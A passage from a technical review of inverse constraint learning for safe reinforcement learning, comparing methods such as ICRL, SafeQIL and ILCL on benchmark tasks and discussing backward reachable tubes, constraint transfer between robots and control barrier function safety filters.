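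The test also fits the method's assumptions better than it appears to. The noise is small, has the same size everywhere and averages to zero, so it rarely gives the expert a reason to avoid a risky action. A deterministic model can infer false constraints when an expert avoids risky shortcuts, but that error would not show up in this test.

### A baseline in newer studies

The benchmark scores are more than three years old, and newer studies mostly test whether another approach does better on harder constraints. SCOPIL, the method in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025), averaged 0.087 violations in a test with two constraints, one "horizontal" and one "cyclic". ICRL averaged 1.54 violations, 0.52 of the horizontal constraint and 1.02 of the cyclic one. Soft actor-critic (SAC), trained on the reward without constraints, averaged 1.99.

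The experts dealt with the cyclic constraint in two ways, and ICRL learned a policy between them that violates the constraint. The paper attributes this to the classifier, which interpolates between the two groups of demonstrations. In principle, further training should correct the error, since the policy visits the region in between and the experts don't. ICRL's failure suggests that the network was too smooth, the training was too short, or λ did not respond.

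Papadopoulos and Vouros compared their method, SafeQIL, with ICRL on four navigation and manipulation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of environments for safe reinforcement learning. They recorded 40 demonstrations for each task by steering the agents from a keyboard. This makes the data more realistic than that of the benchmark, where another learning algorithm generates the expert demonstrations.

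SafeQIL builds on SAC and trains a discriminator φ(s) to estimate the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. In states that look familiar, the agent learns from the task reward. In unfamiliar ones, it learns from a penalty of log φ(s), which is −0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and −4.6 at 0.01. The method also discourages the estimated value of an unfamiliar state from exceeding that of the nearest demonstrated state. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so this is probably a misprint.)

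Papadopoulos and Vouros tested ICRL more carefully than most comparisons do. They tried all three published configurations on the first task and kept the best. They also ran ICRL with the best configuration of the variational method and tuned the regularizer separately for each task. The table gives average reward and average safety cost per run over three seeds. The two PPO rows show agents trained without a constraint, using the same configurations as the two ICRL rows. SAC-GAIL is an imitation method without access to the task reward.

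| Method | PointGoal | PointCircle | CarButton | CarPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
| PPO, ICRL's configuration | 23.6 / 61 | 43.2 / 250 | 11.7 / 460 | 0.4 / 317 |
| ICRL, own configuration | 23.2 / 63 | 28.4 / 178 | 0.3 / 222 | 0.0 / 203 |
| PPO, variational configuration | 26.7 / 57 | 32.6 / 409 | 11.7 / 432 | 0.7 / 239 |
| ICRL, variational configuration | −0.5 / 43 | 8.2 / 34 | −15.8 / 146 | 1.2 / 179 |
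| Variational method | 21.9 / 63 | 26.3 / 5 | −14.1 / 35 | −9.1 / 56 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 45 | 11.9 / 34 | 0.1 / 98 | 0.8 / 88 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34 | 27.1 / 29 | −3.8 / 70 | −0.6 / 57 |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than both versions of ICRL on every task. ICRL trains its policy with PPO, so unconstrained PPO is a better baseline for it than unconstrained SAC, which Papadopoulos and Vouros use. SAC's cost on PointGoal is only 49, so ICRL appears to increase the cost there when the two are compared. Relative to PPO, the learned constraint reduced the cost in seven of the eight comparisons, by between 25% and 92%. The exception was PointGoal with ICRL's own configuration, where the constraint made almost no difference.

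Even with these reductions, ICRL was far from safe. The human demonstrators incurred no cost, while ICRL's average cost was at least 34 on every task. The results also varied widely between seeds. On CarButton, ICRL with its own configuration had a cost of 222 with a standard deviation of 174. SafeQIL earned less reward than the human demonstrators on three of the four tasks and ended with a negative reward on two.

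Papadopoulos and Vouros also trained on two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, and nearly every method got worse. If the constraint is hard and all the demonstrations are safe, more demonstrations should only help, by ruling out false constraints. They attribute the decline to drift in the demonstrator's strategy over several days of recording, which paired similar states with conflicting actions. Such drift would affect ICRL in the same way as the two groups of experts in the SCOPIL study. They did not test this explanation, for example by comparing equally large datasets from one session and from several.

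### Constraints with a memory

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses ICRL as a baseline on rules that depend on the order of events. In one navigation task, an agent must always avoid red regions and must avoid blue ones until it has reached a green one. In another, it must visit red, green and blue regions in that order. In the third task, a roller must stay clear of a surface until it reaches one point, then press firmly on the surface until it reaches a second. In the fourth, a gripper must keep a thin peg in contact with a shallow hole while inserting it.

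Their method, inverse logic-constraint learning (ILCL), writes each rule as a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It alternates between two steps:

1. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas. It prefers short formulas that reject many trajectories of earlier policies, and gives a score of zero to any formula that rejects a demonstration.
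2. A version of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier trains a new policy that maximizes the reward under the best formula.

The learned formulas can come close to the true rule. For the roller, one required a contact force above 1.661, while the true threshold was 1.6.

ILCL had the lowest violation rates in all four training environments. Its highest was 32.5%, in the task with the red, blue and green regions. ICRL violated the constraints much more often, and it earned high rewards in the roller and peg tasks only because its policy behaved as if there were no constraint. In new environments, every baseline except one on the roller task violated the constraint in more than 85.9% of runs. ILCL's rate reached 63.3% on the peg task, although its violations were small.

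ICRL had little chance of succeeding here, because its network scores each step separately and has no record of whether the agent has already reached the green region. Cho and colleagues gave every method the features that the true rule refers to, but ILCL also adds a state variable that tracks how much of the formula the agent has completed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well ICRL learns the constraints it can represent.

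### What a wall on one coordinate can show

The wall tasks test whether the constraint network can pick out the one input that matters from 24 on HalfCheetah and 121 on Ant, which a small grid can't test. If the trained policy stops crossing the wall, the network has learned to use that input or something correlated with it.

However, many wrong constraints would pass the same test. HalfCheetah can earn its reward by running forward, so a boundary at −1, or a constraint against running backward at all, would give a violation rate of zero with little or no loss of reward, just as a boundary at −3 would. If the expert always runs forward, the demonstrations can't distinguish these constraints either. When Gaurav and colleagues did measure the learned boundary, ICRL's error was about as large as if it had learned no constraint.

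Biased Pendulum is the one benchmark task where the exact position of the boundary matters. The cart earns 0.1 points per step at x ≥ 0 and 1 point at x ≤ −0.01, so the best allowed position is the strip between −0.015 and −0.01. A cart that stayed in that strip for the whole run would earn about 100 points, and one that balanced the pole at x ≥ 0 would earn 10. All four methods averaged less than 7. Failure to balance the pole may explain some of this, but the violation rates of 39% to 100% show that they also had trouble staying within the boundary.

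All four methods had their two highest violation rates on Biased Pendulum and Swimmer. In these tasks, the wall is closest to the start, and the easiest or most rewarding direction leads straight to it. The good results on the other robots may therefore depend on having three units of room to turn around before the wall.

We also can't tell from a violation which half of the method failed. The network may have learned the wrong boundary, or the Lagrangian training may have failed to enforce a correct one. According to the benchmark, even a perfect constraint can produce a policy unlike the expert's, because λ is hard to tune. Training a new policy several times under the same learned constraint would help distinguish these two failures.

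The benchmark's highway tasks offer fewer shortcuts, because a car can't avoid the constraint by driving the other way. One task caps the car's speed at 40 m/s, and the other requires it to stay at least 20 m from other cars. The network has to identify the relevant quantity among 78 inputs. MECL broke the speed limit in 31% of runs and the distance limit in 41%. GAIL-Constraint broke them in only 14% and 19%, but it often drove off the road. Both constraints are still thresholds on a single quantity, and the benchmark paper lists this lack of variety as a limitation.

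In more recent tasks, Zhang and colleagues forbid a total angular velocity above 1 across four of Ant's joints and a foot-joint angle above 0.3 on a hopping robot. The reward doesn't include either quantity, so going faster pushes the robot toward the limit only indirectly, through the way it moves. In their two tasks with a speed limit, by contrast, the reward increases with the same speed that the constraint limits, much as HalfCheetah's reward drives it into the wall. They did not include the method of Anwar and colleagues in this comparison, so its performance on these constraints is unknown.

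A small change to the wall would make the test more informative. The region behind it could contain an allowed area with a high reward, which some demonstrations reached through a gap. A policy would then lose reward if it avoided everything behind the wall, and would still break the constraint if it ignored the wall.

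## What the learned constraint represents and when it transfers

Anwar and colleagues argue that many constraints belong to the environment, so constraints learned from one agent should also apply to another with a different body or reward. A speed limit, for example, applies to every vehicle on the road, whatever its engine or destination.

Whether a learned constraint transfers depends on what the network has learned to forbid. A driver who never hits a tree also never drives towards one too fast to stop, and a network trained on that driver's recordings may forbid both. The rule against hitting the tree applies to any car, but the rule against approaching it too fast depends on stopping distance, which varies from car to car.

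### From Ant to two other robots

Anwar and colleagues used the constraint networks trained on Ant, where positions with x < −3 are forbidden, to train two new agents, Ant-Broken and Point. Ant-Broken is the same robot as Ant with the motor torque of two legs fixed at zero. Point earns reward for circling the origin counterclockwise at a distance of 10 units. For each new agent, they ran only the forward step, with the transferred network supplying the cost. They averaged the results over five seeds.

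Only the agents trained with ICRL's network reached the expert's reward. Agents trained with the two adversarial baselines' networks had no violations, but they earned less than an agent trained without any constraint, even though that agent stopped accumulating true reward at its first violation.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baseline networks forbid too many state-action pairs. This is plausible for Ant-Broken, because a robot with two disabled legs moves in ways that don't appear in any recording of a healthy Ant, and a classifier can reject any unfamiliar movement.

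But the transfer procedure may also have disadvantaged GAIL-Constraint. Its policy originally maximized r + log ζ, but in the transfer test the network supplied the cost in the Lagrangian objective, where scores near 0.5 do much more harm. GAIL-Constraint had matched ICRL on the original Ant, so a fairer test would also have trained the new agents on r + log ζ.

Most of Ant's state describes legs and joints that Point doesn't have, so for the Point test Anwar and colleagues retrained the networks on Ant's x and y coordinates alone. They removed 119 of the 121 inputs by hand, and the true constraint depends on one of the two that remained. The test shows that a wall learned from one robot's demonstrations can restrict another robot, but not that the network can learn from the full set of inputs that only position matters.

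Point has one advantage as a test. About 40% of its circle lies behind the wall, so it can't avoid the constraint simply by going the other way. But it can follow the circle to the wall, move straight down along the wall and rejoin the circle.

The printed reward formula omits the distance moved in the y direction, which is probably a misprint. With the usual formula for counterclockwise motion, (x dy − y dx) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − 10|), these D-shaped laps earn about 6.9 points per unit of distance. If the learned wall were at −1, similar laps would still earn about 6.4. Expert-level reward therefore rules out a network that forbids most of the circle, but not one whose boundary is two units off.

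### States from which failure is inevitable

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) argues that constraint learning recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, not only those where it has already happened.

The failure set F contains the states that break the true constraint, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube (BRT) of F contains F itself and every other state from which the agent can't guarantee that it will stay out of F forever if disturbances such as wind push it in the worst possible way. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, calls the states in the BRT but outside F inevitable collision states.

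Suppose a car drives straight at a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². A car with speed v and maximum braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Here that is 100/10 = 10 m, so the boundary of the BRT is 10 m before the wall. At 9 m the car isn't touching anything, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at 3.2 m/s. The table shows how the boundary moves with speed and braking.

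| Speed | Braking 2.5 m/s² | Braking 5 m/s² | Braking 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 2.5 m | 1.25 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 10 m | 5 m |
| 20 m/s | 80 m | 40 m | 20 m |

With d for the distance to the wall, the whole BRT follows from one function,

V = d − v²/(2b),

which is the gap that remains if the car brakes as hard as it can. A negative V means that a crash is inevitable. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes a function of this kind for more complicated systems by working backwards from the failure set. According to Derajić, the standard grid-based solvers are practical only up to about five or six state variables, far fewer than Ant's 113. Qadri and colleagues therefore suggest constraint learning as another way to approximate a BRT, and one that doesn't require knowing the failure set.

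### Why the network learns the larger set

The argument by Qadri and colleagues has two parts. The first compares two experts with the same reward, one of whom must stay out of F and the other out of the whole BRT. Both have the same best policies:

- An expert that stays out of F can't enter the BRT, because it would then be unable to avoid F.
- An expert that stays out of the BRT also stays out of F, because F is part of the BRT.

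Demonstrations therefore can't distinguish the two constraints, just as they can't with the corridor that leads only into a forbidden pit. They also can't distinguish either constraint from any set between F and the BRT, so this part of the argument doesn't yet explain why a method would learn the BRT.

The second part shows that one kind of method does. It uses a classifier and assumes that both the expert and the learner have an entropy bonus:

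1. In the first round nothing is forbidden, so the learner's policy visits every state with some probability, including those in the BRT.
2. The expert visits every state outside the BRT and none inside it.
3. The best classifier gives each state the cost log(ρ_policy / ρ_expert). This is infinite inside the BRT, where ρ_expert is zero, and finite everywhere else.

The states with infinite cost are exactly the BRT, after a single round.

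The proof assumes an exact solver and an expert that visits every safe state. If the demonstrations come from several tasks, the experts only need to cover the safe states collectively. The proof also assumes that every safe state can be reached without passing through the failure set. For example, a courtyard surrounded by a moat may be safe, but no safe expert could reach it, so the classifier would forbid it too.

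With limited data, a real network will also forbid some safe states that the expert rarely visits.

Other methods do not necessarily learn the BRT. The ICRL likelihood is the same for the BRT and F, because they rule out the same trajectories, apart from runs that end just before the crash. A preference for the smallest constraint would favor F. Gradient training, however, pushes down the network's output for every state-action pair that the policy visits more often than the expert does. These pairs include the last 10 m before the wall, so the network tends towards the BRT wherever the policy has been.

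A method can also avoid learning the BRT by fixing the form of the constraint in advance and modeling the dynamics separately. Zhang and colleagues did this and located HalfCheetah's wall almost exactly. ICSDICE, which infers the constraint from visit frequencies, used the same form but placed HalfCheetah's wall too close to the start and BlockedAnt's almost a unit too far back, at −3.99. A learned BRT can only make a constraint too large, so it doesn't explain the BlockedAnt error.

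### Experiments with two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested their result on a simulated car whose state consists of its position and heading. The car moves forward at 0.6 by default, and its controls change its speed and turn it. A disturbance pushes it at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile version can change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at up to 1.5, while both limits are 0.7 for the less agile version. The obstacle is a circle of radius 1.

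The two BRTs differ because the cars can reverse at different speeds. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, fast enough to back away from the obstacle even against a diagonal push of 0.85. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so a push towards the obstacle makes it collide unless it turns away early enough.

They computed the true BRTs on a grid with 200 intervals in each of the three dimensions. They then trained constraint networks with Kim and colleagues' multi-task game, using about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals. The network outputs values from −1 to 1, and they counted a state as unsafe if the output there exceeded 0.6. For both cars, the learned region looked similar to the true BRT, and it was larger for the less agile car. They attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations covered poorly.

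The comparison is mostly visual. Qadri and colleagues also report accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores over three seeds, but according to the caption, these compare the learned constraint with the true failure set. If so, the scores don't measure how well the network recovered the BRT. The difference in the learned constraint's size between the two cars is better evidence, because the obstacle was the same for both.

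They add that earlier studies mostly used agile systems, whose BRT is so close to the failure set that the difference is easy to miss.

### Which transfers work

If the network has learned a BRT, the constraint depends on the demonstrator's brakes as well as on the wall. Suppose the constraint is learned from a truck that brakes at 2.5 m/s² and then applied to a car that brakes at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car has to start braking 20 m from the wall, although 10 m would be enough. It covers those 20 m in 4 seconds instead of 3.

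A hard constraint doesn't correct this. Yue and colleagues give conditions under which a learned cost still forbids the right state-action pairs in a new environment, but here the cost also forbids pairs that have become safe.

A constraint learned from the car transfers to the truck without loss if the truck's policy plans ahead. The constraint allows the truck to be 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, but a truck that brakes from there enters the forbidden region 5 m before the wall, so the policy must start braking at 20 m. A controller that checks only its next step would start braking 10 m from the wall and hit it at about 7 m/s.

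In general, the new agent's best policy is the same for any constraint that lies between the failure set F and the agent's own BRT. Qadri and colleagues reach this conclusion for a demonstrator so agile that its BRT equals F. However, they also say that transferring a constraint from a moderately agile robot to a less agile one makes the policy too cautious.

That doesn't follow from the paper's assumption that the more agile robot's BRT lies inside the less agile one's. If the less agile robot can stay safe forever from some state, every state on a route that keeps it safe is outside its own BRT, and so outside the smaller one too, which means the transferred constraint never blocks that route.

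Both transfer tests by Anwar and colleagues avoid the difficult case. One applies a constraint learned from a healthy Ant to Ant-Broken, which is the easier direction because a healthy Ant can do anything that Ant-Broken can. In the Point test, the network received no speeds, so it couldn't learn a stopping distance that depends on speed. If Ant sometimes walked slowly up to the wall, a network that receives only position would learn the location of the wall itself. A more revealing test would be to learn the constraint from Ant-Broken and use it to train a healthy Ant.

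The speed limit is also an easy case. On a level road, any vehicle below the limit can stay below it by not accelerating, so the BRT is no larger than the failure set. But if the limit drops at the entrance to a village, a heavy truck has to slow down earlier than a car, and a constraint learned from the truck's demonstrations would again be too strict for the car.

One of the two remedies Qadri and colleagues suggest is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics, as Anwar and colleagues did for Point. This requires knowing which features those are, and the new agent must be able to match the expert's behavior on them.

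The other is to learn a constraint from each of several robots and forbid only the states that all of them forbid. In the braking example, this gives the BRT of the robot with the best brakes, so the other robots' constraints help only by removing random errors. The method would be more useful with robots that have different strengths, such as one that brakes well and one that turns well.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* tests a related kind of transfer, in which a robot learns from demonstrations with one object and handles new objects with different dynamic properties. The paper compares its method with five baselines in a total of 6,000 simulated tray-carrying, wiping and wall-following environments.

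Derajić's work on robot navigation separates the two parts of the constraint by writing the safety function as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a nonnegative correction. In the braking example, these are d and v²/(2b). The distance comes from the robot's sensors and a neural network learns only the correction, so the network's errors can never make an observed obstacle look safe. ICRL can't use this method directly because the obstacle's location is unknown. But the same separation would make transfer easy, since each robot could receive d and calculate its own correction.

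### Building a safety filter from the learned constraint

If the robot stays the same, learning a BRT can be an advantage. A safety filter checks the commands of another controller and changes them only when they would make the robot unsafe. The filter needs a set of states that the robot can stay inside forever, and the complement of the BRT is such a set.

A control barrier function (CBF) describes such a set by a number B that is zero or positive inside it. In every state, at least one action must satisfy

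dB/dt + αB ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of B.) The condition lets B fall quickly while it is large, but less and less quickly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

For the car with 5 m/s² brakes, we can use B = d − v²/10. With α = 1 and a speed of 10 m/s, the condition limits the acceleration u to

u ≤ B/2 − 5.

If the driver wants to hold that speed, the filter does nothing at 20 m from the wall, where B is 10. At 15 m it brakes at 2.5 m/s², and at 10 m it brakes at the full 5 m/s². Using the distance alone as B would fail, because at 9 m and 10 m/s no amount of braking could satisfy the condition.

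Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, train a neural network as the CBF. They assume known dynamics and a reference controller that performs the task but ignores safety, which takes the place of the known reward. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the reference controller and label a state unsafe if its learned cost is at least δ.
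2. Train B to be positive on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones, and to satisfy the CBF condition on safe steps.
3. Run the reference controller again with a filter based on B, which replaces each unsafe action with the closest permitted one.
4. Retrain the cost network to separate these trajectories from the expert's.

To save time, the main experiments train B only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the controller searches a grid of actions and, among those that don't lead to a forbidden state at the next step, picks the one closest to the reference action.

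The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal. The third column gives results for a CBF trained with the true safety labels. ROCBF, an earlier method, treats the edge of the region covered by the demonstrations as unsafe.

| System | Learned constraint | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 | 0.0 / 9.8 |
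| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0.0 |

The learned labels were almost as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but not for the quadrotor, which has six state variables. Training B in every round reduced the quadrotor's collisions to 9.3% and took about 25% longer, so the shortcut accounts for part of the gap. Without a CBF, checking the learned constraint one step ahead led to collisions in 24% to 32% of runs, depending on the grid. If the learned set had been exactly the BRT, a sufficiently fine one-step check would have been enough to avoid collisions, because every state outside the BRT has a safe action.

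The robot in the first row can stop instantly, so its BRT is just the obstacle. The network marked the obstacle as forbidden, but it also marked distant areas that the demonstrations didn't cover.

The demonstrations suited the method unusually well because Yang and Sibai generated them the same way the method models an expert, by adding a safety filter to the reference controller. They acknowledge that the learned constraint will be too conservative if an expert departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety.

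The results also depend strongly on δ, which they set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the system. They suggest choosing δ by trying several values on validation data. But if validation means counting collisions, someone must already be able to recognize the failures the method is supposed to infer.
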